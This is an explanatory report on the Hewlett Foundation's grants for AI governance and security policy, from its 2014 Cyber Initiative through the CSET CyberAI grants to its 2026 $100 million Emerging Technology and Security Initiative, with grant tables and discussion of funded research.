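# The Hewlett Foundation's grants for AI governance and policy

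## What is the Hewlett Foundation, and how did it come to fund work on AI?

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation is a private grantmaking foundation in Menlo Park, California, and one of the largest in the United States. Bill Hewlett, the engineer who co-founded the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, and his wife Flora set it up in 1966 with their own money. It has no connection with HP or Hewlett Packard Enterprise, according to its *About Us* page. It held about $13.9 billion in assets at the end of 2024, the latest date with figures on that page, and awarded $631 million in grants that year. About 130 people work for it. The astrophysicist Amber Miller has been its president since September 2024.

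Most of the Hewlett Foundation's money goes to causes that have little to do with computing. It funds work on climate change, reproductive health and women's economic empowerment around the world, on democracy, schooling and land conservation in the United States, and on the arts in the San Francisco Bay Area. Outside these standing programmes, it runs time-limited initiatives, each on a single problem. It also keeps a yearly reserve for one-off grants, and the foundation's *Special Projects* page lists exploring possible new initiatives as one use of that reserve.

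The Hewlett Foundation began funding work on AI through one of its time-limited initiatives, the Cyber Initiative, a cybersecurity policy programme that ran from 2014 to 2023. When the foundation announced its $100 million Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which covers AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, it described it as building on the Cyber Initiative (Hewlett Foundation, 2026).

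### The Cyber Initiative

In March 2014 three of the foundation's staff, including its then president Larry Kramer, asked the board for $4 million a year for five years to fund work on cybersecurity policy. The money would come from a nuclear security programme that was winding down. *A Proposed Cyber Initiative* (Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer, 2014) argued that government and industry were spending enormous sums on computer security with no policy framework to guide them. The Department of Defense alone reportedly planned to spend $23 billion between 2014 and 2019. Officials told the Hewlett staff that few if any resources went into long-term thinking.

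The staff learned from their interviews that the field barely existed. Most interviewees could name only one or two people they would take a hard question to, and they usually named the same ones. Government officials spoke of "cybersecurity", engineers of "computer security" and many companies of "infosec", and the different terms reflected real disagreement over which threats mattered. Think tanks received little money for this work, and it came mainly from companies, so the results could be accused of bias. One interviewee compared the situation to nuclear strategy before the economist Thomas Schelling and others worked out a theory of deterrence.

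To fill the gap, Garcia and colleagues wanted to pay for meetings of experts from different sectors, competing analyses of the big questions (such as who should govern the internet and what information government and industry should have), and missing research. They did not propose a position of their own because they thought it was too early and they knew too little. They also hoped to draw in other funders, since $4 million a year would not be enough to build a field. The memo does not mention artificial intelligence.

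The Hewlett Foundation later summarised the programme in three aims on its programme page: a set of core institutions with deep expertise, a supply of people with both technical and non-technical training, and ways to translate expert work into something decision makers and the public could use. It also described itself there as "explicitly agnostic as to specific policy outcomes".

A tax rule then tripled the budget within the year. In a post for the Hewlett Foundation, Kramer explained that staff discovered over the summer of 2014 that the foundation had to pay out up to $50 million more than planned by 31 December to keep the excise tax on its earnings at 1 per cent. The board put $5 million of this towards the Ebola outbreak in West Africa and let the staff invite proposals for the rest from the University of California, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford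 University. Each received $15 million in November. Kramer justified the choice of schools by citing their faculty, their independence from government and industry, and their role in training people. He also acknowledged that few institutions could absorb $15 million quickly and use it well.

The grants raised the Hewlett Foundation's five-year commitment to cybersecurity from $20 million to $65 million, which the foundation called the largest by a private donor to the field up to then. MIT planned to develop measurements and models that policymakers could use. Stanford chose to focus on the trustworthiness and governance of networks. Berkeley founded the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity to study how the security problem might change in different possible futures. The subject was already wider than hacking. In Campus Technology's *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford*,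 Daniel Weitzner, who led the MIT programme, included policy for drones and self-driving cars among its likely topics.

In 2017 the board renewed the programme through 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* put the new commitment at $50 million over five years. The staff began giving larger, longer and more flexible grants to fewer think tanks. They treated four as anchor grantees: the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the R Street Institute, the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Hewlett later funded the launch of CyberAI, a project on AI and cybersecurity.

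By October 2023 the programme had awarded $163.6 million, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). This included $157 million in 344 grants and $6.6 million in 74 contracts for charitable work that the foundation commissioned directly. The average grant was about $456,000, but grant sizes varied widely. The three founding university grants made up 29 per cent of the grant money. In 2022 and 2023, four more grants of $5 million to $6 million each went to Florida A&M University, Florida International University, Spelman College and Turtle Mountain Community College, to widen the range of people entering the field. Together, these seven grants to higher education made up more than two-fifths of the total.

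### The evaluation and the exit

Hewlett commissioned two outside reviews of the whole programme. The consultants Camber Collective carried out the first in 2016, halfway through the original five years. Informing Change, a consulting firm in Oakland, began the final one in the summer of 2022. Its evaluators read internal memos, field scans and earlier evaluations, used survey data that Camber had collected, and interviewed foundation staff, consultants, other funders and a sample of grantees.

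They concluded that the field was stronger and better connected than in 2014, and that the evidence "strongly supports" most grantees' view that Hewlett had a significant impact on it. Enrolment in cyber programmes at the grantee universities had risen, and other universities had started their own programmes. However, interviewees disagreed about whether better communication had improved policymakers' understanding of the subject. Demand for graduates in cyber policy was still low, and grantees said the divide between technical and policy people persisted.

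It is harder to say how much of the growth to credit to Hewlett. Many of the interviewees had received Hewlett's money or worked for the foundation, and interviews cannot show what would have happened without the programme. Cyberattacks were on front pages throughout the decade and would have drawn people into the field anyway. The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* says that its grants both created interest in the field and benefited from interest that was already growing.

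Informing Change expected the university programmes to outlast Hewlett's support, but could not tell whether the think tanks and other non-academic groups had enough funding to continue without it. The founding memo had made attracting other funders a goal in its own right. Some interviewees thought the size of Hewlett's early grants had instead discouraged other foundations, which may have concluded that their money was not needed.

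The evaluation's executive summary mentions AI once, in its passage on think tanks. Grantees and experts told the evaluators that Hewlett's money had helped create new think-tank bodies able to hire researchers on "emerging cyber developments like AI and machine learning". The passage treats AI as a branch of cyber policy. The evaluators did not count the AI work or assess its quality, so the passage shows little more than that such work existed under the programme.

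The Cyber Initiative closed at the end of 2023 because the foundation had always meant it to be temporary. The 2014 proposal was for five years, and the 2017 renewal set the final date. In *Building the cyber policy talent pipeline*, a post about a review of its university grants due in 2021, the Hewlett Foundation's staff were already asking how to prepare for the 2023 exit. The foundation set a fixed end because it reasoned that a field which always needs one foundation has not really been built. Informing Change, the foundation's evaluator, accepted the plan but described the need for further support as "present and urgent".

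### How AI fitted under "cyber"

Hewlett had no AI programme before 2024, but it could fund AI work because it defined "cyber policy" broadly. A 2017 internal budget memo, quoted by Informing Change, extended the term beyond computer security to "the full range of related policy issues", giving internet governance, net neutrality, encryption, surveillance and privacy as examples. The memo did not list AI, but the broad wording was meant to let organisations see themselves as part of the field while keeping their own specialities, so an organisation whose work shifted towards AI could stay in the programme.

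It also helped that much of the money was general support, meaning funding for an organisation or one of its programmes as a whole, which recipients could move between topics as these changed. Hewlett took no side on policy outcomes, so grantees weren't tied to a fixed agenda.

The programme's staff saw AI as part of their subject. Eli Sugarman, who was then the programme officer and now heads the new initiative's start-up phase, told interviewer Roya Pakzad that AI and automation would "change the world in many ways", and immediately discussed their use in detecting network intruders.

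By 2023, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a Hewlett grantee, had moved into AI. Its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* (2023) had sections on an AI Security Initiative and the fellows of an AI Policy Hub, as well as on cybersecurity clinics and the defence of Taiwan. Hewlett gave the centre another $300,000 in May 2023, but the description in the grant record, Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2023), still opens with the centre's interest in "cyber" and "security" and its study of possible futures, in almost the same words as in 2014.

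### How to read a Hewlett grant record

The foundation publishes each grant on its own page in an online database. The four records below show the main fields. The first, Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2014), covers the founding grant to Berkeley's centre, and the second, Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2021), covers a small grant to the same centre. The third covers the 2023 grant just described. The last, Hewlett Foundation's *Candid* (2012), covers a grant to a nonprofit that collects data on charities and foundations.

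| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Date awarded | Term | Type of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, to establish the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $15,000,000 | 20 November 2014 | 60 months | General Support/Program |
| UC Berkeley, for the centre's website redesign | $40,000 | 9 June 2021 | 12 months | Project |
| UC Berkeley, for the centre | $300,000 | 31 May 2023 | 12 months | General Support/Program |
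| Candid, for general operating support | $100,000 | 13 November 2012 | 12 months | General Support/Organization |

A grant's amount covers its whole term, so Berkeley's $15 million over five years should be compared with a one-year grant as $3 million a year. The term may not match the dates of payment. Hewlett made the 2014 university grants to pay out money before the end of that year, although the grants ran for five years.

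Grants are dated by when they were awarded, which affects any yearly total. The Hewlett Foundation's *2023 Audited Financials* (2024) records grants as an expense under "grants awarded, net of cancellations", while its *Form 990-PF (2023)* (2025), the tax return for the same year, has a line for grants paid. A five-year grant can count entirely in one year when measured by awards but across several years when measured by payments, so figures from the two documents can't meaningfully be added together. The $631 million figure for 2024 measures awards.

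The type of support shows how freely a recipient can spend a grant. A "Project" grant pays for one defined task, such as the website. A "General Support/Organization" grant goes to a whole organization to spend as it sees fit. A "General Support/Program" grant gives the same freedom to one part of a larger institution, so a foundation can support a research centre without giving the money to the university as a whole.

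For AI, the useful distinction is between AI-specific and mixed grants, which none of the database fields above records. An AI-specific grant has a published purpose that is mainly work on AI. A mixed grant goes to a body or programme that works on AI among other subjects, so the AI share is unknown. The $300,000 for Berkeley in 2023 is a mixed grant. Some of it may have paid for work on AI, or other donors may have funded all of the centre's AI work, and the record is consistent with both. The founding grant of 2014 is harder to classify because the centre took up AI only after Hewlett had written the grant description. It seems wrong to count it as AI money at all, though without it there would probably have been no centre to host an AI Policy Hub.

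This is a large problem because Hewlett favours flexible grants. They made up nearly three-quarters of the money it awarded in 2024 across all its programmes, and the public record does not show how recipients divided that money between subjects, or what Hewlett's staff and the grantee understood about AI when they agreed the terms. New grants are also missing until the board has approved them. Searching the database for "artificial intelligence" will therefore produce a total that is too low, while counting every mixed grant in full will produce one that is too high. Some of Hewlett's mixed grants are so large that the two totals can differ by many millions of dollars.

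## Which AI grants did Hewlett make before it had a programme for AI?

Between 2017 and 2024 the Hewlett Foundation made at least four AI-specific grants, of between $275,000 and $3 million each. One went to a pooled fund on the ethics of AI, and the other three went to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. In the same years several organisations that Hewlett funded for work on cyber policy also took up AI, but for most of them it is hard to tell whether Hewlett's money contributed to this.

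### The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund

In January 2017 Hewlett and other donors launched the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which aimed to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI. Hewlett's share of the $27 million they had committed was $1 million, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, committed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and Jim Pallotta, the founder of the Raptor Group, committed $1 million.

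Hewlett provided about 4 per cent of the money. The three large donors planned to run the fund with the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society through a governing board, whose announced members did not include Hewlett.

The January figure was a pledge. Hewlett Foundation's *The Miami Foundation* (2017) dates the award to 7 August 2017 and gives its term as 12 months. The money went to the Miami Foundation, which handled the fund's finances. The fund had announced its first awards four weeks before Hewlett's award, so they probably did not depend on Hewlett's million.

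Omidyar Network (2017) reported that the first round gave $7.6 million to nine organisations. Harvard and MIT received $5.9 million of it for work on criminal justice, self-driving vehicles, and the quality of news and information. Seven other groups shared $1.7 million. AI Now, in New York, planned to study bias, data collection and healthcare. Access Now, in Brussels, was to work with data protection authorities on guidelines for the European Union's new privacy law. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, was to bring lawyers and engineers together on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a system produced a given result. Data & Society planned to study the human labour behind supposedly automated systems. The money also funded a research conference on fairness in machine learning and groups in Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro.

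This agenda concerned fairness, accountability and privacy, mostly in civilian uses of AI. It had little in common with the Cyber Initiative, and Hewlett's later AI-specific grants concerned national security instead.

The fund ran until 2022 and awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees. In August 2021, the Miami Foundation hired the research firm Caribou Digital to evaluate it. In their evaluation, Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) counted $26 million raised, including Hewlett's $1 million. Their list of donors leaves out Pallotta, which would explain the difference from the original $27 million.

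The fund gave out its money in three ways, and very little of it through open competition:

| Route | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to Harvard and MIT | 5 | $14,482,436 |
| Grants to organisations found through the director's and the two universities' networks | 29 | $8,093,448 |
| An open call on AI and the news, in 2019 | 7 | $750,000 |

Harvard and MIT received over 60 per cent of the money. The fund's organisers wanted what they called a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and no very formal selection process. This led to a narrow set of recipients. Academic institutions received 80 per cent of the funding, and only six grantees were outside the United States. Etulain and colleagues thought the fund could have done more to diversify its grantees, given its international ambitions, and suggested that future funders cap the number of grants to any one type of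 organisation.

The grantees produced over 250 publications and more than a dozen products. One in four grantees linked a specific change in policy or company practice to their work. They claimed a part in improving information on Twitter and Google, and in checks for bias in AI systems at Amazon and HSBC. The public-sector examples were all local and American, including a ban on face surveillance technology in Massachusetts. However, most of this evidence comes from grantees' own reports, survey answers and interviews, and an organisation that campaigned for a law has an incentive to claim some credit for it. Seven grantees, which received $1.4 million in total, reported no effect beyond their outputs.

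The growth of new organisations is easier to check. The Markup, a news organisation, used its grant as seed money and had raised $25 million by the time the grant ended. DigiChina began as a project at the think tank New America and became a programme at Stanford University with funding for several years. Hewlett's share in any of this is small. Because the donors pooled their money, nobody can trace a particular project to Hewlett's $1 million.

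### CSET and the CyberAI project

CSET opened in January 2019 to study how emerging technologies affect security and to advise policymakers. In November of that year Hewlett awarded it $2 million over two years to start the CyberAI project. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) sets out four areas for the project to begin with:

- an introduction to where AI and cybersecurity meet
- what AI could do, then and later, for attacks on computer systems
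- what it could do for defence
- an introduction to accident risk in cyber operations.

CSET explained the reasoning in its announcement, *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*. Ben Buchanan, the Georgetown scholar who led the project, argued that automation could make an attack spread further as well as faster. The project would therefore examine whether automated attacks raise the risk of accidental damage and escalation, and what this means for stability between states. But he thought AI could greatly reduce the danger if it got better at detecting intruders. He also wanted to study the security of AI systems, which attackers can manipulate through adversarial learning (feeding a system inputs designed to make it fail).

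Hewlett renewed the grant in March 2022 with $3 million over three years. By then the planned work went beyond primers. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2022) lists three areas: how AI might change cybersecurity, how AI tools used in cyber operations might fail or be vulnerable, and competition between countries over both technologies. The planned research covered how machine learning could improve defence and whether other nations' pursuit of AI and cyber capabilities might threaten strategic stability. It also covered the future of disinformation campaigns, which was not on the 2019 list.

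Together the two grants gave CyberAI $5 million over five years, as CSET noted when it announced the renewal. Both provided $1 million a year, and the second was larger because it covered a longer period. This report counts both grants as AI-specific, although CyberAI is as much a cybersecurity project as an AI one, because nearly all of its listed questions are about AI and Hewlett included AI in the grant's purpose from the start.

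The third grant came in October 2024, ten months after the Cyber Initiative had closed. It gave CSET as a whole $275,000 over 12 months. The grant description, Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024), emphasises AI and treats cybersecurity as only one field of application, alongside the military and biotechnology. Its other subjects are the future of work, geopolitical competition and international cooperation on AI. This remit is much broader than CyberAI's, but the yearly funding was little more than a quarter of what CyberAI had received.

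The three grants total $5,275,000. That is consistent with CSET's *Funding Policy*, which lists Hewlett among donors of between $1 million and $10 million. Only Open Philanthropy is in the band above.

CyberAI has continued since the grants ended. Counting from the award dates, the second CyberAI grant ended in March 2025 and the general CSET grant in October 2025. CSET's *CyberAI* page lists reports from September 2026, including one on ways to verify the location of AI chips, which would help regulators catch smugglers. Informing Change had been unable to tell whether Hewlett's think tanks could manage without the foundation. CyberAI evidently managed for at least the first year, but it was better placed than most because it belongs to a centre with other large donors.

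### A CyberAI study of machine-written disinformation

In 2021 CSET published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in which CyberAI's researchers studied whether GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI had introduced the year before, could write propaganda. Axios reported that Buchanan, then the director of CyberAI, was one of its authors. It is unconfirmed whether Hewlett's 2019 grant paid for the study. If it did, the grant's flexibility let CSET study a model that did not exist when Hewlett made the grant.

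OpenAI gave the researchers free access to GPT-3, which was not yet open to the public. They tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, usually with a person writing the prompts and choosing among the results.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Writing a medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after further training |
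| Rewriting news articles with a different slant | Reasonable, in a small test |
| Inventing conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Easy imitation of the style, with unknown effect on readers |
| Writing messages to divide people by race, religion or other group | Credible within minutes when a person helped, with stereotypes and racist language |
| Changing people's views on a political question | Some success with survey respondents |

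For the last task, the researchers surveyed people on the withdrawal from Afghanistan and on sanctions against China. The share of respondents opposed to the sanctions doubled after they read five short messages against them written by GPT-3. Humans had removed the weaker messages, so the result measures the combined work of GPT-3 and the people who made the selection.

They concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation operation but would let them produce passable or good messages on a far larger scale. They called this a low-end estimate, because a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples. They also thought machine-written text would be hard to recognise, and advised defenders to target the fake accounts that spread it.

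Later research supports the low-end estimate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when these experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. This seems to be mainly because AI can bring up more information more quickly. With coaching, the experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human speed and message length.

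*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models with real campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Of the seven, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Later evidence gives less support to tailoring messages to a reader's politics, an idea raised in the 2021 study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports mixed findings. One 2024 study found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while large experiments in 2025 found only small gains from personalisation and much larger ones from filling a message with facts.

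All these experiments measure how much a text or conversation persuades the person who reads it. A real campaign must also reach its audience, so the advice about fake accounts still makes sense.

### Cyber grantees that took up AI

Three other grantees worked on AI during Hewlett grants whose published purposes did not mention it. Florida A&M University is the only one of the three for which there is good evidence that Hewlett's money supported the AI work.

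UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity started its AI Security Initiative in about 2019, and by 2023 the programme was substantial. Its director, Jessica Newman, published a taxonomy of what makes an AI system trustworthy, to accompany the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A team led by Anthony Barrett wrote a guide to managing the risks of large language models and other general-purpose systems. The center reported that several companies and government agencies had adopted the taxonomy. NIST also made it one of the few outside resources in its online centre for trustworthy AI, which is better evidence of the taxonomy's usefulness than the center's report because NIST made that choice itself.

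Hewlett's $300,000 grant to the centre in 2023 probably paid for little of this directly. In its annual report, the centre thanked the foundation for "strengthening our reserves", which suggests that it saved at least part of the money. Reserves help a centre take on new subjects, but that is a weak reason to count the grant as AI funding.

The case for counting the Institute for Security and Technology is weaker still. The institute is an Oakland nonprofit that tries to connect Silicon Valley with policymakers in Washington. In June 2022 Hewlett gave it $1 million over two years for its cyber programme, and Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology* (2022) describes its work "specifically in the cybersecurity space". In December 2023, while that grant was running, the institute published a study of how the risks of advanced AI models change as developers move from restricting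 access to releasing models and their components openly, described in Institute for Security and Technology's *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023). However, Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Reduction Initiative* credits the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation with supporting this line of work. Hewlett may have helped by helping to sustain the organisation. It also gave the institute a separate two-year grant for general operating support, listed in Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology*, but the amount and date are unconfirmed.

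In March 2023, Hewlett granted $5 million over five years to Florida A&M University (FAMU), a historically Black university in Tallahassee, to create a Cyber Policy Institute. The Cyber Initiative ended its work on training with this grant and three others to colleges. Hewlett Foundation's *FAMU* (2023) refers to "digital sciences" and their effect on society but does not mention AI. Nor does the announcement of all four grants (Hewlett Foundation, 2023).

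The institute has since made AI a large part of its work. *FAMU Cyber Policy Institute Expands AI, Cybersecurity Initiatives with Hewlett Foundation Support* (Johnson, 2025) confirmed the $5 million and attributed the institute's growing list of activities to it. Ten students joined a first group of AI interns and worked on an AI product for businesses. The institute also held a year-long public series of 12 one-hour sessions on AI and its importance in higher education, and was launching two certificate programmes in cyber policy and AI.

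Most of this is teaching and public education. FAMU lists AI governance among the institute's research subjects, but in December 2025 the institute's white papers and its advice to university leaders on AI policy were still plans for 2026. Hewlett's grant has paid for some AI work at FAMU, but so far for little that policymakers outside the university could use.

### The grants from 2017 to 2024

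Hewlett also made at least one economics-related grant in these years that touches on AI, giving MIT $500,000 in October 2022 towards a joint post in computer science and economics. Hewlett Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2022) mentions AI only as one of the subjects of MIT's college of computing, so this is a mixed grant at most. A year earlier Hewlett had funded a new MIT centre on the economy and society, which Hewlett elsewhere calls the Shaping the Future of Work Program and which studies why jobs have got worse for workers without college degrees. The table leaves this grant out because its stated purpose in Hewlett Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2021) is new thinking about political economy and does not include AI.

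The table may omit grants made by other Hewlett programmes. For mixed grants, it shows the full award.

| Recipient | Amount | Date awarded | Term | Purpose | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Miami Foundation | $1,000,000 | 7 August 2017 | 12 months | Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund | AI-specific |
| Georgetown University (CSET) | $2,000,000 | 11 November 2019 | 24 months | Starting CyberAI | AI-specific |
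| Georgetown University (CSET) | $3,000,000 | 14 March 2022 | 36 months | Continuing CyberAI | AI-specific |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $1,000,000 | 6 June 2022 | 24 months | Cyber programme | Mixed |
| MIT | $500,000 | 20 October 2022 | 12 months | Joint post in computer science and economics | Mixed |
| Florida A&M University | $5,000,000 | 20 March 2023 | 60 months | Creating the Cyber Policy Institute | Mixed |
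| UC Berkeley | $300,000 | 31 May 2023 | 12 months | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | Mixed |
| Georgetown University (CSET) | $275,000 | 26 October 2024 | 12 months | CSET as a whole | AI-specific |

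## What has Hewlett funded since 2025, and what is its $100 million initiative for?

Since 2025 the Hewlett Foundation has made at least four grants for work on AI and other emerging technologies, totalling $9.65 million. At least half of that money was for testing the area before the foundation committed to a full programme. It made that commitment in July 2026 with the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which has a target of $100 million through 2031. Almost none of the $100 million has a publicly known recipient yet.

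### The return to the field

Amber Miller became president of the Hewlett Foundation nine months after its Cyber Initiative ended. In 2025 she brought back Eli Sugarman, who had led that programme, as director of Special Projects, the foundation's reserve for one-off grants. The foundation announced that he would start on 14 April.

Special Projects was a convenient place to start because, according to the Hewlett Foundation's page on the portfolio, its grants do not need an overall strategy. AI was probably on Miller's agenda before Sugarman arrived, because a version of the page that does not yet list Sugarman lists Sherry Huang as adviser to the president on AI.

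Sugarman worked on technology policy in the years in between. The Hewlett Foundation's page *Eli Sugarman* lists a post as vice president at the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, and a fellowship at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Schmidt philanthropy. There Sugarman worked on AI and cybersecurity and co-founded ROOST, a project on open online safety tools.

In February 2026 Hewlett announced $10 million in exploratory grants and planned to give another $10 million over the rest of the year. The foundation named two recipients in its announcements, Vanderbilt University and the Hoover Institution, which received $2.5 million each.

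### Vanderbilt's test system for influence campaigns

Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security received its grant for two years from 1 October 2025, four months before Hewlett announced the exploratory round. The institute's Wicked Problems Lab is using it to build the Synthetic Information Filtering Testbed (SIFT), a secure system for studying how hostile actors use AI to spread propaganda. Vanderbilt University plans three functions for it:

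- generating messages with AI that imitate a hostile influence campaign
- detecting machine-written messages among real online conversations
- identifying the patterns, coordination and networks behind large campaigns.

The first function lets the researchers measure how well the second works. On a real social network, nobody knows how many messages come from machines, so a detector's misses can't be counted. If the researchers plant the fakes themselves, they can count both the misses and the false alarms. But a detector that does well on the lab's own fakes may do worse against a campaign that uses another model or has people edit the text.

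If machine-written text is as hard to recognise as CSET expected in its GPT-3 study, SIFT's work on networks is more promising than its work on single messages.

By the end of the grant, Vanderbilt intends to release SIFT to others who work against influence campaigns. It hopes policymakers will use the findings when they consider new laws. The lab may also spend some of the money on other urgent security problems, and has invited officials and researchers to suggest them. How it will divide the money is not public. The grant still counts as AI-specific because SIFT is the only project Vanderbilt names.

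### Hoover's Tech Futures Lab

The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, is using its $2.5 million grant to start the Tech Futures Lab. It announced the grant on 10 February 2026, according to Content Engine LLC, which republished the release. The lab aims to anticipate technological surprises that could leave the United States at a disadvantage, particularly as China's abilities grow.

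The lab will rely mainly on foresight exercises, bringing researchers, inventors, investors and officials together for war games and scenarios about how a technology might develop. It will look for weaknesses and opportunities and publish assessments, some deliberately contrarian. Amy Zegart and Herbert Lin, both fellows at Hoover, lead the lab. Maria Langan-Riekhof, who will help develop the lab, used to run the CIA's Red Cell, a unit whose job was to challenge the agency's assumptions.

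The grant also supports Tech Track II, a yearly meeting of government leaders, technology executives and academics. Zegart chairs it with H. R. McMaster. The Hoover Institution wants the meeting to produce ideas and partnerships that strengthen American advantages.

This grant is only partly for AI, because the lab will also study bioengineering, quantum technology, energy and space. It will be hard to evaluate, since there is nothing to observe afterwards if an exercise helps officials avoid a surprise. Zegart has promised indicators as well as policy advice, and outsiders could at least compare these with later events.

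### Virginia's test of AI in the biology laboratory

Hewlett's largest known AI grant since 2025 went to the University of Virginia on 12 September 2026. It funds a study of whether an AI model's score on a biology benchmark (a standard set of test questions) predicts what a person can do with the model's help, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. A model may answer questions about pathogens well and still be unable to get a beginner through an experiment. Stephen Turner, who leads the study, argues that companies, governments and funders rely largely on benchmark scores when they judge the danger.

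The study will work as follows:

1. The team recruits about 150 advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students in biology and related fields.
2. It assigns them at random to use either a leading AI model or only a web search.
3. The students write or correct laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment.
4. Signature Science, a company working with the university, scores each protocol and tries to carry it out in a real laboratory. Its staff do not know which group wrote it.

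All the experiments use harmless organisms and standard cell lines. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in skill, so a difference in results would come from the AI. The laboratory staff don't know which group each protocol came from, so they can't take more care over one group's.

This is a much better test than a benchmark alone, but it could miss a small effect, because each group will have only about 75 students if the team divides them evenly. The students already know some biology, and professionals will do the laboratory work, so the results won't show whether AI could help a complete novice do that work. Comparing AI with a web search also answers only half of Turner's question. To find out whether benchmark scores predict real help, the team would need to compare models with different scores, or compare one model's results across tasks on which its scores differ.

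Turner's colleagues Tom Hartvigsen and Chirag Agarwal will separately test whether they can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without making it less useful. If they can, developers might not have to choose between releasing a risky model and withholding a useful one. The university's National Security Data and Policy Institute will connect the results to current policy decisions. Of the known grants, this one bears most directly on AI governance, because governments and companies could use the findings to decide which test results should trigger safeguards.

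### How much of the money has a known recipient

Virtual Routes, which runs a European cybersecurity fellowship, has received $1.25 million over three years to set up an Emerging Technology and Security Observatory. It announced the grant in *The Emerging Technology and Security Observatory*, which is undated but probably appeared in or after October 2026. *Program Director*, Virtual Routes' advertisement for the head of the observatory, describes the observatory's subject as the effects of emerging technologies on international security and global affairs, which makes this a mixed grant. The job is in the United Kingdom, and the observatory seems to be the only one of the four projects outside the United States.

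| Recipient | Amount | Date | Term | Purpose | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt University | $2,500,000 | Began 1 October 2025 | 24 months | SIFT and other security research | AI-specific |
| Hoover Institution | $2,500,000 | Announced 10 February 2026 | Unconfirmed | Tech Futures Lab and Tech Track II | Mixed |
| University of Virginia | $3,400,000 | 12 September 2026 | Unconfirmed | AI benchmarks and laboratory ability | AI-specific |
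| Virtual Routes | $1,250,000 | Unconfirmed, probably 2026 | 36 months | Emerging Technology and Security Observatory | Mixed |

The money for Virginia and Virtual Routes may have come from either the second exploratory round or the new initiative, so the next table gives ranges. These ranges are based on the assumption that the exploratory money is separate from the $100 million.

| Announced money | Total | With a known recipient | Without one |
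|---|---|---|---|
| First exploratory round | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Second exploratory round | $10 million | Up to $4.65 million | $5.35 million to $10 million |
| Emerging Technology and Security Initiative | $100 million | Up to $4.65 million | $95.35 million to $100 million |

These figures are provisional because Hewlett may have made other awards that neither it nor the recipients have announced, and its grants database may list more. Other parts of the foundation could also fund AI work. *Amber Miller, President of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, Poddtoppen's summary of an interview with her, describes AI as a growing concern across Hewlett's work on climate, democracy and education.

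### The $100 million initiative

The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced the initiative on 16 July at the Aspen Security Forum. The board had approved its strategy that month. It has three priorities:

- **Critical infrastructure:** defending power grids, water systems, hospitals and the information ecosystem against attackers who use AI.
- **Technology vulnerabilities:** reducing the security risks of AI and other fast-moving technologies, beginning with biotechnology and quantum computing.
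- **Global governance:** helping US states, allied governments and others to develop rules and norms, while also supporting American leadership.

Universities, think tanks, civil society organisations and other independent institutions in the United States or abroad can receive grants. The list does not include companies.

Vanderbilt's project fits the first priority only because Hewlett counts the information ecosystem as infrastructure. Virginia's fits the second, and the observatory may belong under the third. None of the four known grants has the stated purpose of protecting power grids, water systems or hospitals, although Hewlett lists these first in its description. No known grant is mainly for quantum computing either.

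The target averages about $20 million a year over five years, compared with about $16 million a year for the Cyber Initiative. US consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2018, around the middle of the Cyber Initiative, so the two programmes are about the same size in real terms, and the new one has to cover three technologies. But Hewlett may spend more than the target, since it eventually spent eight times as much on the Cyber Initiative as its staff had first requested.

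Hewlett has not said explicitly whether the exploratory grants count towards the $100 million. It wrote that the initiative "builds on" them, which suggests that they are separate. The dates also suggest this, because five full years ending in 2031 would begin in 2027, after the exploratory grants. If the grants are separate, Hewlett plans to give $120 million in all; otherwise, about $80 million remains for later grants.

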